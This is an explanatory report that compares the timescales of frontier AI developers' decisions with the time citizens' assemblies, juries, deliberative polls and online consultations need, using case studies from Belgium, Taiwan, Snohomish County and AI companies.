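# Timescales of frontier AI decisions compared with the timescales of deliberative processes

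## What is being compared, and how to tell whether a decision can be deliberated

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These frontier developers largely decide for themselves how much computing capacity to build for a model, when to train it, and who may use it. Public authorities, and occasionally the companies, have asked randomly selected members of the public to study a hard question together and recommend what to do. More than 1,000 such exercises have taken place worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, which also describes them as slow and hard to scale. Whether public deliberation can keep up with the companies' decisions depends on how long each takes, and the answer may differ from one decision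 to another.

### The complaint that politics is too slow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he writes, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks some slowness is justified, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects often stay hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. For that reason Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and he worried that policymakers' first moves were at least a year behind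 the technology.

Amodei is not a neutral source, since he runs one of the companies that set the pace, but others agree with him. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study (a survey that questions experts over several rounds) on European AI policy, in which 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate within ten years. Slowness only partly explains the missing rules, though. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Karen Kornbluh (2026) also accuses the US administration of not wanting to control the technology at all, which a faster procedure would not fix.

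Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who designs citizens' assemblies, applies the complaint to deliberation itself. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she writes that if there were a few years to spare, the right course would be in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She doubts there is that much time, so she would start with a worldwide consultation held mainly online, "the only format fast enough", and add slower stages if time allows. She also argues, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), that a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments could slow the development of frontier AI.

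Amodei compares the time Congress needs to pass a law with the progress of a whole technology, and Landemore compares the time needed for a worldwide assembly with an uncertain date by which AI may have become far more powerful. Neither writer measures how long a particular decision takes. Developers make some choices in days and others over years, and a citizens' assembly can finish in much less time than Congress may need for a statute. Even if politics is slow and AI is fast, the public may still have time to deliberate over a particular decision, such as one about a data centre.

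### What a frontier developer decides

A developer first commits to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that a model needs. It then starts a training run, the period of computation that produces or substantially improves a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then alternate between further training and tests until the model meets their specifications. Once the model works, the developer decides whether its own staff may use it. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen even if the model is never released. The developer must also judge how dangerous the model is. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy saying which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold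 is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The last large decision is whether to release the model, either to everyone or to selected users. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download.

These choices can follow one another closely. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, Anthropic saw signs worrying enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The company later concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, which it sets at compressing two years of progress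 into one. It also decided against a general release and offered the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The card appeared on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Such a lag is normal. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

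### What separates deliberation from polling and voting

An ordinary opinion poll records what people think when the pollster reaches them, and most of them have had little reason to study the question. A vote produces a decision and gives each voter an equal share in it, but voters can take part without learning anything or talking to anyone. Deliberation adds information, discussion and time to revise one's view. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) define it as weighing competing considerations through discussion, in which participants should back their arguments with reasonably accurate facts, hear the contrary arguments, listen with respect, and judge each argument on its merits. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a 2020 OECD study that draws on 282 cases, Claudia Chwalisz calls the result considered public judgement, as opposed to public opinion. A small representative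 sample can deliberate and stand fairly for the population, but this leaves out almost everyone else.

The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, shows the difference because it contains an ordinary poll. As Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains, a random sample answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups with trained moderators, questions experts who disagree with each other, and then answers the same questionnaire again. In London in January 2010, support for making members of parliament and civil servants disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. In South Korea in August 2011, support for the country having nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. The lab runs these polls and picked these examples itself, and a before-and-after comparison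 cannot by itself show that discussion caused the change. A control group helps with the second problem, and the lab used one in an October 2025 poll on AI law, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 people in the control group.

Deliberation can also change the form of the answer. In November 2025 the same lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, its account of the event, reports that participants were wary of medical and financial uses but open to them if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. A yes-or-no survey would probably have recorded the wariness but missed the condition, which is more useful to a company deciding how to release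 something.

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, demographically balanced group that learns about an issue, deliberates and writes recommendations. In a consultation, an authority invites comments on a proposal within a fixed period, and the people who reply have selected themselves and need never meet. Landemore's quick first stage, in which people would answer an AI system's questions, is closer to a consultation than to an assembly. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, favour using AI to help people deliberate, but they argue that understanding other people's views and revising one's own cannot go faster without losing the change of mind that gives deliberation its value. They think software should speed up access to information but not the thinking itself. They don't measure this limit, so they give no figure in days.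 If they are right, a process shorter than some minimum length may still collect opinions, as a consultation does, but it is no longer deliberation.

### Three durations and a test

Comparing a decision with a deliberation takes three measurements:

- The **full window** runs from the time when someone inside an organisation first considers a choice until the choice becomes costly to reverse.
- The **public window** is the part of the full window that remains after outsiders learn of the choice.
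- The **process time** runs from the decision to hold a deliberation until its conclusions reach the decision-maker. It includes recruiting participants, preparing the briefing and writing up the results, as well as the meetings.

A decision is within deliberative reach if

process time ≤ public window.

The test was made for this comparison, and none of the writers above proposes it. It uses the public window because outsiders cannot organise a deliberation about something they have not heard of. A company could begin sooner by recruiting a panel under a confidentiality agreement, but that would go against the principles of good practice that Chwalisz sets out, under which the public can see the process and all stakeholders have a chance to address the participants.

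When a decision fails the test, comparing the process time with the full window shows why. If the process time is longer than the full window, the obstacle is speed, because the conclusions would have come too late even if the company had announced its thinking on the first day. If the process time fits within the full window but not the public one, the obstacle is secrecy, because earlier disclosure alone would have left enough time.

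In an invented case, a company begins to discuss a new use for one of its models, and 30 weeks later the choice becomes hard to reverse. The company says nothing in public for the first 26 weeks, so the full window is 30 weeks and the public window is 4. A citizens' panel on the question would need 17 weeks. That is too long for the public window but would fit within the full window, so the obstacle is secrecy. The company could have made room for the panel by disclosing its plans at week 13 instead of week 26. It could still do so by holding the choice open for 13 weeks longer than it intended. If organisers relied on speed alone, they would have to fit 17 weeks of work into 4, a cut of more than three quarters, and the warning from Enríquez and colleagues would start to apply.

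If the full window were 12 weeks and the other two numbers stayed the same, the public would still get 4 weeks, so the case would look the same from outside. But the panel would be 5 weeks short even if the company disclosed the choice on the first day, so the obstacle would now be speed. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing when the company first considered the choice, which is the date outsiders are least likely to have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little the public and policymakers know about how developers build and test most advanced models, and especially about internal deployment. The full window will often be an estimate, and if it starts from the first documented step, it will probably be too short.

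### Limits of the test

The test does not require anyone to heed the result, so a process can finish in time and change nothing. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much power a democratic process has over a decision. At level 0, the company or regulator decides alone. At level 1, a democratic process informs the decision. At level 2, the process produces a decision that stands unless the company or regulator vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand, and at level 3 the decision is binding. Two further levels cover processes that start automatically and public control over when to use them. In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI exercise, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. The paper places this exercise arguably at level 1.

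The test also does not establish which decisions deserve the effort. Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for handing over a decision when it burdens or benefits third parties, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Some decisions are poorly suited to deliberation however much time is available. Chwalisz lists questions of national security, yes-or-no questions, and problems at a late stage where few solutions remain. A vote on whether to release a finished model could fit all three descriptions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 forum post, adds the diagnosis of technical incidents, which requires specialist knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share.

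The test also counts every week of a window as equally useful, which the Collingridge dilemma makes doubtful. In the invented case, disclosure at week 13 would give the panel enough time, but the company might not have any test results to show the panel yet.

A window does not always close at a fixed time, because some decisions can be reversed later. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, but if it sells access to a model on its own computers, it can withdraw that access, though this would lose it some revenue and inconvenience customers. Amodei wants unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed". If the company or a government is prepared to accept these consequences, a deliberation that ends a month after the release can still affect the decision.

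## How long citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and consultations take

Most of the time in a deliberative process goes to recruiting participants and preparing evidence before the participants meet. The most complete figures come from the OECD's 2020 study of cases from 1986 to 2019. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report there that participants met for 3.7 days on average, spread over 6.6 weeks, while most processes took about six to seven months from start to finish.

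The averages hide large differences between formats. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of the same study, breaks them down using 289 cases:

| Format | Participants (average) | Meeting days | Weeks from first to last meeting | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 | 6 |
| Citizens' jury or panel, all types | 34 | 4.1 | 5 | 115 |
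| Jury meeting on separate weekends | 35 | 4.1 | 7 | 90 |
| Jury meeting on consecutive days | 30 | 3.4 | 0 | 23 |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 | 19 |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | 0 | 14 |

The figures for assemblies rest on six cases from Canada and Ireland, most of them about electoral systems or constitutional questions. They also partly reflect a heavy workload, since the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 dealt with five subjects, from abortion to climate change. A citizens' jury goes through the same phases as an assembly, but with fewer people and in fewer days. Organisers do not always use the two names consistently. Česnulaitytė moved five exercises that their organisers had called assemblies into the jury category because they were designed like juries, and most of the "assemblies" on AI described below belong there too. Below, "jury" means the format that takes a few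 days or weekends and "assembly" means the format that takes most of a year, whatever the organisers call them.

The OECD's database has since grown considerably. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* counts 733 processes up to October 2023 but gives no new durations, so it does not show whether organisers have become faster, though the recent cases on AI suggest they have not.

### Mandate, recruitment and evidence

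Before an assembly can begin, it needs a mandate from a public authority, which has to agree to hold it, find the money, choose a question and say what it will do with the answer. The OECD has no average duration for this stage. Choosing the question takes some care, because it must leave room for several answers, keep the group off side issues and state the trade-offs. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also want the authority to commit in advance to responding, and they cite evidence that this commitment is one of the main reasons people accept the invitation and stay to the end. Because the commitment is a political promise, politicians may take a long time to make it.

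Setting up an assembly can take months, even in Ireland, which has held several well-known ones. On 9 June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, as its vice-chair James Geoghegan announced in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 3 November he was still proposing one, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). Those 21 weeks fall before the process time begins, but they would still use up the public window of any decision the assembly was supposed to inform.

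Recruitment usually works as a lottery in two stages. The organisers send letters to thousands of random addresses, up to about 30,000 for a national process, and then draw the participants from those who volunteer, so that the group matches the population in age, gender, place of residence and income or education. In the 63 cases with data, this took three to eight weeks. Organisers can instead pay a polling company to recruit a matching sample directly, but this took at least four weeks and sometimes more than eight. People need time to receive the letter, think about it, and arrange to be away from work or children on fixed dates. A shorter deadline would tend to favour people with few other commitments, which is the kind of bias the lottery is meant to avoid.

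Organisers can prepare the evidence at the same time. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė have data on 98 cases in which an independent team wrote the briefing materials, planned the agenda and got ready for the first meeting. This took 12 weeks or more in 48% of cases and at least five weeks in 98%. A handbook they draw on recommends information kits of 50 to 200 pages for a jury. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė consider choosing the speakers and priority reading arguably the hardest part of the design, because every side with a stake in the question should get a fair and equal hearing. If the team rushes this choice, critics can claim that the result was fixed. The Irish assembly also received 13,075 outside submissions on abortion, far more than its members could read, so the organisers gave them a random sample of 300.

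### Learning, deliberation and drafting

Members spend the first sessions learning from experts and interested parties, who present their views and answer questions. In 35% of the 157 cases with data, members could ask for further information or speakers. Organisers leave weeks between meetings partly to allow for such requests, since it takes time to find a new speaker or write an extra paper. An assembly's 47 weeks contain fewer than 19 days of meetings. Holding the meetings on consecutive days would shorten the process by most of a year, but members would lose the chance to follow up on gaps they found in their knowledge.

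Involve, a British charity that organises public participation, sets a minimum of 30 hours over four days for a citizens' assembly, with several meetings and time for reflection between them. It considers 45 hours or more desirable. The OECD's study had a much lower threshold and included any process with at least one full day of face-to-face deliberation. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, citing a practitioners' handbook, report a common finding that rushing leads to a rushed decision. None of this comes from an experiment that gave similar groups the same question and different amounts of time. The minimum therefore rests on the experience of people who run these events. Their experience deserves some weight, but they also have a professional interest in longer events.

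Members spend the last meetings writing proposals, commenting on each other's, revising them and voting. A common rule of thumb is that about 80% of the group must be able to live with a recommendation, and a group that starts out divided needs several rounds to reach that level. The writing can continue after the last vote. In the Irish assembly, the staff wrote the report with input from the members, sent it to some of them for comment and asked the whole group to approve it. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate of 2019–2020 had legal experts help members with the wording, so that parliament could debate the proposals directly.

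### The official response

The decision-maker's response adds to the total time. In two thirds of the roughly 100 cases for which the OECD study has data, the authority discussed the recommendations with the participants in person. The study gives no average response time. Response times in individual cases range from days to more than a year.

In 2014, Melbourne's city council asked 43 residents to advise on a ten-year, five-billion-dollar financial plan. They met six times over four months. The council then took seven months to announce a plan that accepted ten of their eleven recommendations. The European Commission has been quicker. Its panel on the next long-term EU budget finished in May 2025, and the Commission proposed the budget on 16 July, according to its *Citizens help shape the EU’s long-term budget*. A later panel, on fairness between generations, held its last session in November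 2025, and the Commission presented its strategy on 5 March 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *EU citizens' assemblies*. A seven-year budget takes much longer than two months to write, so the Commission must have had most of its proposal ready before the budget panel reported.

Governments can respond to an assembly long before they act on its recommendations. President Macron replied to the French climate convention in June 2020, eight days after its final vote, and said he accepted nearly all of its 149 proposals. The resulting climate law came into force only in August 2021, even though the convention had help with legal drafting. In Ireland, the assembly voted on abortion in April 2017 and the referendum took place in May 2018. Much of that delay comes from parliamentary and constitutional procedures. A company's board could accept or reject a recommendation within days, so a government's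 response time is a poor guide to how long a frontier developer would need.

### Deliberative polls and consultations

A deliberative poll takes a single weekend, and nobody has to negotiate a text because the result is a set of questionnaire answers. The format saves little preparation time. The organisers usually rely on a polling company for recruitment, which takes a month or two, and they have to write a briefing that opposing sides accept as fair. Česnulaitytė classes deliberative polls with the formats that deliver considered opinions, and says that limited time makes the results of these formats less detailed than a jury's recommendations.

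Official rules on the length of consultations differ between jurisdictions. The European Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines of 2021 allow 12 weeks for a public consultation and four weeks for comments on the draft of a detailed implementing measure. Under the British government's Consultation Principles of 2018, a consultation should last for a "proportionate" time rather than a fixed period, and the government should publish a response within 12 weeks of the closing date or explain why it has not. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum time for comments on a proposed regulation, but under Executive Order 12866 of 1993 agencies should in most cases allow at least 60 days.

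An authority needs four to twelve weeks for the open period of a consultation, plus time to write the proposal beforehand and read the replies afterwards. This is less time than a jury needs, mainly because nobody has to recruit or teach the respondents. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite research showing that people who answer open calls are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban, and that organisations with much at stake tend to dominate. A regulator can still learn from a consultation that a rule would be unworkable or that an industry dislikes it.

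### Assemblies on AI

Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held a civic assembly (another American name for a citizens' assembly) on how the county government should use AI. Its organisers call it the first civic assembly on AI policy, although the Belgian and Swiss panels described below came earlier. The county council voted for the process in July 2025, planned to post invitations in February 2026 and expected meetings in April and May, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The first weekend began on 2 May, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, and the third was in June. The members were due to present their report to the council on 8 July.

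The process took about a year from the council's vote to the report. The starting date is slightly uncertain because both the newspaper and the organisers link the choice of AI as the topic to press reports that appeared only in late August 2025. Counted from then, the process took 45 weeks. The three weekends and the writing of the report took less than ten weeks, while seven months passed between the vote and the invitations. A better-prepared organiser could probably have shortened that gap without changing the deliberation.

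The members passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). They called for a new oversight board, for humans to make all final decisions, and for staff to disclose when they had used AI to answer a resident's email. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments narrowly failed, with 79% support. The organisers report that 40 residents took part, the number they had planned for, but KNKX, whose reporter attended, and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* both give 29. Mehr Demokratie puts the work at around 40 hours, which comfortably meets Involve's minimum.

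The county was using AI before the assembly met. During the first weekend, members saw a list of its tools, which included Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and software that suggests questions to emergency operators. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools. The assembly's recommendations concerned the rules for later use, not the original choice, but they did not necessarily come too late, because the council can still withdraw or restrict the tools. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council had formally recognised the assembly's work by 13 July. The council planned to hold public hearings and then say which proposals it would adopt and why.

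Belgium moved faster at national level. During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, the foreign ministry asked 60 randomly selected residents for their views on the future of AI in Europe. The consultancy that ran the panel gives 1 December 2023 as the start of the project in Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Its final report, also by Missions Publiques, allows an unusually exact timetable:

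| Step | Date | Weeks since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Project begins | 1 December 2023 | 0 |
| 16,200 invitations go out | 9 January 2024 | 6 |
| Draw of 60 people from 1,170 volunteers | 29 January | 8 |
| First weekend | 24–25 February | 12 |
| Second weekend | 23–24 March | 16 |
| Third weekend and vote | 20–21 April | 20 |
| Presentation to governments and EU institutions | 25 May | 25 |

Even so, the panel missed the most important European decision on AI of those years. Petit and Oleart (2026) point out in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the EU institutions agreed on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, eight days after the project began. The organisers were instead aiming at the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which European leaders adopted on 27 June, about a month after the presentation. The organisers asked for broad "visions" instead of detailed recommendations, and left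 out technical points that might "quickly become obsolete". That is sensible when a panel takes half a year while the technology changes, but it also makes the result harder to apply to any particular decision.

Petit and Oleart, who observed the panel, think it had a more serious problem than its timing. They call the problem citizenwashing, meaning the use of citizens to give the appearance of public support to policies already made. They say that the agenda took the further development of AI for granted, and that the organisers changed the speakers before the last weekend because they found the members too critical. This is one interpretation, and other observers might have reached a milder one. But a panel that meets after the main decision is easier to use in this way, since its members can do little except endorse the decision or complain about it.

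French-speaking Switzerland held a smaller exercise in 2025, in which 40 randomly selected citizens made 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. They met for four full days, almost exactly the OECD average for a jury.

### Typical process times

The OECD's figures give a rough total for each format. Each total combines 12 weeks of preparation, which is close to the median, with the averages for meetings and the upper end of the range for recruitment.

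| Format | Before the first meeting | First to last meeting | Process time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 12 weeks | one weekend | about 12 weeks |
| Quick jury (recruitment during preparation) | 12 weeks | 5 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Ordinary jury (recruitment and preparation in turn) | 12 + 8 weeks | 7 weeks | 27 weeks |
| Assembly (recruitment during preparation) | 12 weeks | 47 weeks | 59 weeks |

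The 27 weeks for an ordinary jury are consistent with the six to seven months that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė give for most processes, and with the Belgian panel's 25 weeks. The 60 weeks for an assembly is a round figure based on six cases, so the true figure for a single, narrower question could be much lower. The totals exclude any delay between the decision to hold the event and the start of work on it, which lasted several months in Snohomish County. They also exclude the time needed to finish and present a report, which was five weeks in Belgium.

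A determined organiser could cut the process from 17 weeks to less than six by recruiting during five weeks of preparation and then holding a jury on consecutive days. Each part of this schedule has a precedent, but only 2% of the cases with data had less than five weeks of preparation, and a jury without breaks does not meet Involve's requirement of time for reflection. Six weeks is therefore about the minimum that in-person practice supports. Online formats, such as Taiwan's 2024 assembly, can save some of the remaining time.

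### What a standing assembly would save

An authority that expects a series of questions could keep a standing panel instead of setting up a new one each time. Toronto's Planning Review Panel had 28 randomly selected residents. They received four days of training and then met for 11 full days between 2015 and 2017, after which the city drew a new group. When a question came up, the panel already had a mandate, a budget, staff and members who knew the basics.

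A standing panel saves less time than this list suggests. Recruitment often runs alongside the preparation of evidence, and in that case removing it doesn't bring the end date forward. Somebody still has to write a briefing on the new question and find speakers who disagree about it. A standing panel saves the general part of that work, such as explaining how city planning operates or, for a panel on AI, what a training run is. If this cut preparation from 12 weeks to the five that almost every case needed, a jury's process time would fall from 17 weeks to about 10. This is an estimate, because nobody has published a comparison of standing and one-off panels on the same kind of question. The gain would be larger compared with an ordinary jury at 27 weeks, and the authority would also avoid the political delay that has held up the Irish assembly on AI.

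A permanent citizens' body saves recruitment time only if it keeps its members, as Toronto's did. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a standing council of 24 citizens sets the agenda and starts separate citizens' panels without waiting for politicians to propose them, but each panel still has to be put together. The European Commission has a regular programme and experienced contractors, but it also recruits new people for every topic. For its 2026 panel on democracy, recruiters went door to door in 150 places from 22 May to 7 June, and the closing session ended on 22 November, according to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy*. That is six months, no faster than a one-off jury.

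Such a body must also meet often enough. Eleven meetings in two years is one every nine or ten weeks, so a question that came up just after a meeting could wait longer than a quick jury takes from its first weekend to its last. A panel meant for urgent questions would need the right to call extra sessions and members who could attend at short notice, which again favours people with free time. After two years, members also know far more than the public they were drawn from, and lobbyists know who they are. Replacing members regularly, as Toronto did, reduces both problems but requires another lottery and another four days of training each time.

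## How much time online and AI-assisted deliberation saves

Besides keeping a standing panel, organisers can try to save time with software. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that many technologists, practitioners and funders promote AI as a way to make deliberation cheaper, faster and larger. So far, AI has increased the size of deliberations more than their speed. Software can summarise dozens of discussions in an afternoon, but summarising was never the slowest stage.

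### Which stages software shortens

Recruitment is faster when organisers send text messages instead of letters, and people need less notice for an online afternoon than for three weekends away from home. But the response rate is lower. Taiwan's government texted 200,000 numbers for the assembly described below and received 1,760 usable replies, or 0.9%, while about 7% of the Belgian panel on AI's invitations produced volunteers. When fewer people reply, those who do are more likely to be unusually interested in the subject.

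Online meetings remove travel, and live translation and captions let people who speak different languages talk to each other directly. Software can also do part of a moderator's job. The Stanford platform that Taiwan used allots speaking time, encourages quiet members and keeps a transcript, so organisers can run many small groups at once without hiring a moderator for each. Enríquez and colleagues see the same advantage in AI generally, because adding a participant takes some computing and hardly any staff time. This allows larger deliberations but doesn't shorten the discussion itself. Chwalisz and colleagues have doubts about software that decides who speaks and enforces rigid time limits, which is close to what the Stanford platform does. They prefer tools that help human facilitators improve.

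The clearest time savings come after the discussion. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, recalls that a report on so many group discussions usually takes days, and that AI produced one the same day. Software can also help a group write a common text. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, collects a short written opinion from each member of a small group. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predictions as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise it and get a revised version.

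Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the AI mediator wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and that participants endorsed the AI's statements more than the humans'. A full round on one question took about 15 minutes. Most of these researchers work for the company that built the system. The participants could also give an opinion straight away on the questions they were asked, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. People who first had to learn what a training run is would need more than 15 minutes.

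The other stages hardly change. A council still has to vote for an assembly and fund it. AI can draft a briefing overnight, but people on opposing sides have to read it and accept it as fair. It can also turn a thick information pack into a podcast, which members still have to listen to before making up their minds. On the official response, Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist but that public institutions lack the staff, procurement rules and legal frameworks to use them well.

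### Taiwan's assembly on deepfakes

In early 2024, scammers in Taiwan were using deepfakes, realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people, in online advertisements. According to Tang, the government could not simply censor them, so it asked the public what to do. The official subject was broader and covered how large platforms should use AI to protect the accuracy of information. The dates for most of the steps come from official sources, including the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, the *Next-generation anti-fraud strategy guidelines, version 1.5* (2024) from the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, and Taiwan Today's *EY welcomes LY's passage of fraud-fighting regulations* (2024). The last two dates come from an announcement by the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024).

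| Date in 2024 | Step | Weeks since 6 February |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Seven experts advise on the briefing and suggest speakers | 0 |
| 23 March | 447 people deliberate online | 7 |
| 17 April | The ministry discusses the results with AI companies | 10 |
| 9 May | The cabinet approves a draft law against fraud | 13 |
| 12 July | The legislature passes the law | 22 |
| 31 July | The law comes into force | 25 |
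| 30 November | Detailed rules for online advertising take effect | 43 |

The ministry must have decided to hold the assembly before 6 February, so the process took at least seven weeks. That is no faster than the six weeks a determined organiser could manage in person. But this assembly had 447 members, in 44 groups of about ten, while an average citizens' jury has 34. The university that ran Taiwan's assembly had already organised two national online deliberations with Stanford, and that experience may have saved as much time as the software did.

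*Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) describes a deliberation that took a single afternoon. Participants watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each, held two rounds of discussion and put questions to experts. Even this short process changed some opinions. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83% to 56%. But the average score on the knowledge test rose by only half a question.

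Tang says that the process created a consensus, with more than 85% agreeing with the final package of policies. The ministry's survey suggests that much of the agreement already existed. For example, support for heavy fines on platforms that damage the accuracy of information by misusing AI was 90% before the discussion and 86% afterwards. The organisers matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region, but educated people were heavily overrepresented, with 88% of participants having a college degree.

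The assembly's results reached frontier developers quickly. At the April meeting, Meta and OpenAI provisionally agreed to submit language models to the government's new testing centre, the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported. The assembly's contribution to the law is less clear. The cabinet had adopted an anti-fraud strategy in 2022 and revised it in 2023, and the law also covers banks and telephone companies, which were not among the assembly's topics. Its advertising rules resemble what participants asked for. Platforms must verify who is behind an advertisement and act within 24 hours when the authorities notify them that it is fraudulent. The assembly probably gave public backing to a law that was already in preparation, and may have influenced the part about platforms. Even with that earlier work, the detailed rules did not take effect until 36 weeks after the participants met.

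### Other fast exercises

Meta has organised the largest online discussions. In 2022, according to Landemore, it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, in small groups, to discuss harassment in its virtual-reality platform. It held two more of these Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, on generative AI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript of the April meeting in Taiwan, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records a Meta representative describing one of them. Participants from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain were excited about AI but worried about misinformation and privacy, and they favoured labels on AI-generated content. Meta replied that it was working on labels with the rest of the industry, a modest commitment because other companies were already doing so.

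In the best-known public exercise by a frontier developer, the Collective Constitutional AI exercise of 2023, about 1,000 Americans voted on proposed rules for a chatbot or added their own, but did not discuss them with each other (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, using Polis, a website that finds groups of people who vote alike. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a response to a growing view that developers should not decide alone how their models behave. Landemore notes that the model trained on the public's rules gave less biased answers in some areas than Anthropic's standard model. She also complains that a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the new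 constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026. Anthropic did not use its existing, quick method of asking the public for that document.

Anthropic has since gathered answers quickly by having its chatbot, Claude, conduct interviews. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to take part, and it reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. Participants discussed their hopes and fears for AI only with Claude, so none of them heard another participant's objections. All of them were already customers.

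California's state government first used its Engaged California platform to consult people after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and has since used it to ask about AI's effects on work and society. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels regards the platform as a working example of the AI-supported online discussions that Landemore wants. He doesn't say how many people took part or how long the consultations lasted, so the example can't yet help estimate how long such a process takes, but it does show that a government can keep a platform and its staff ready between questions.

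### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore wants to begin with a worldwide consultation in which AI systems would ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Their answers could produce an interim draft "within months". Online deliberation would follow, with people talking in real time and AI systems facilitating. She expects this to take longer than the consultation but still be fast enough, though she gives no figure. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would then lead to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts. This stage would take several years.

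Anthropic needed one week for its interviews, so most of the months in Landemore's estimate must be for work before and after the questioning. The companies would have to agree to take part, and someone would have to write questions that make sense in dozens of countries. The organisers would then have to turn the answers into a draft that people in different regions recognise as theirs.

The plan depends on the AI companies because only they can reach so many people at once, which is awkward when the subject is how to govern those same companies. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Asking the questions gives the companies less power than making the decisions would, but whoever writes the questions can strongly influence the answers. Landemore would have the United Nations convene the final global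 assembly so that the companies would not control the outcome. If time ran out before that assembly met, however, only the companies' consultation would have taken place.

### AI agents that stand in for citizens

Some researchers also want to save citizens' time. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that democratic feedback takes years or decades while technology changes quickly. They imagine AI agents that negotiate over infrastructure in real time, but say the approach is still mostly theoretical.

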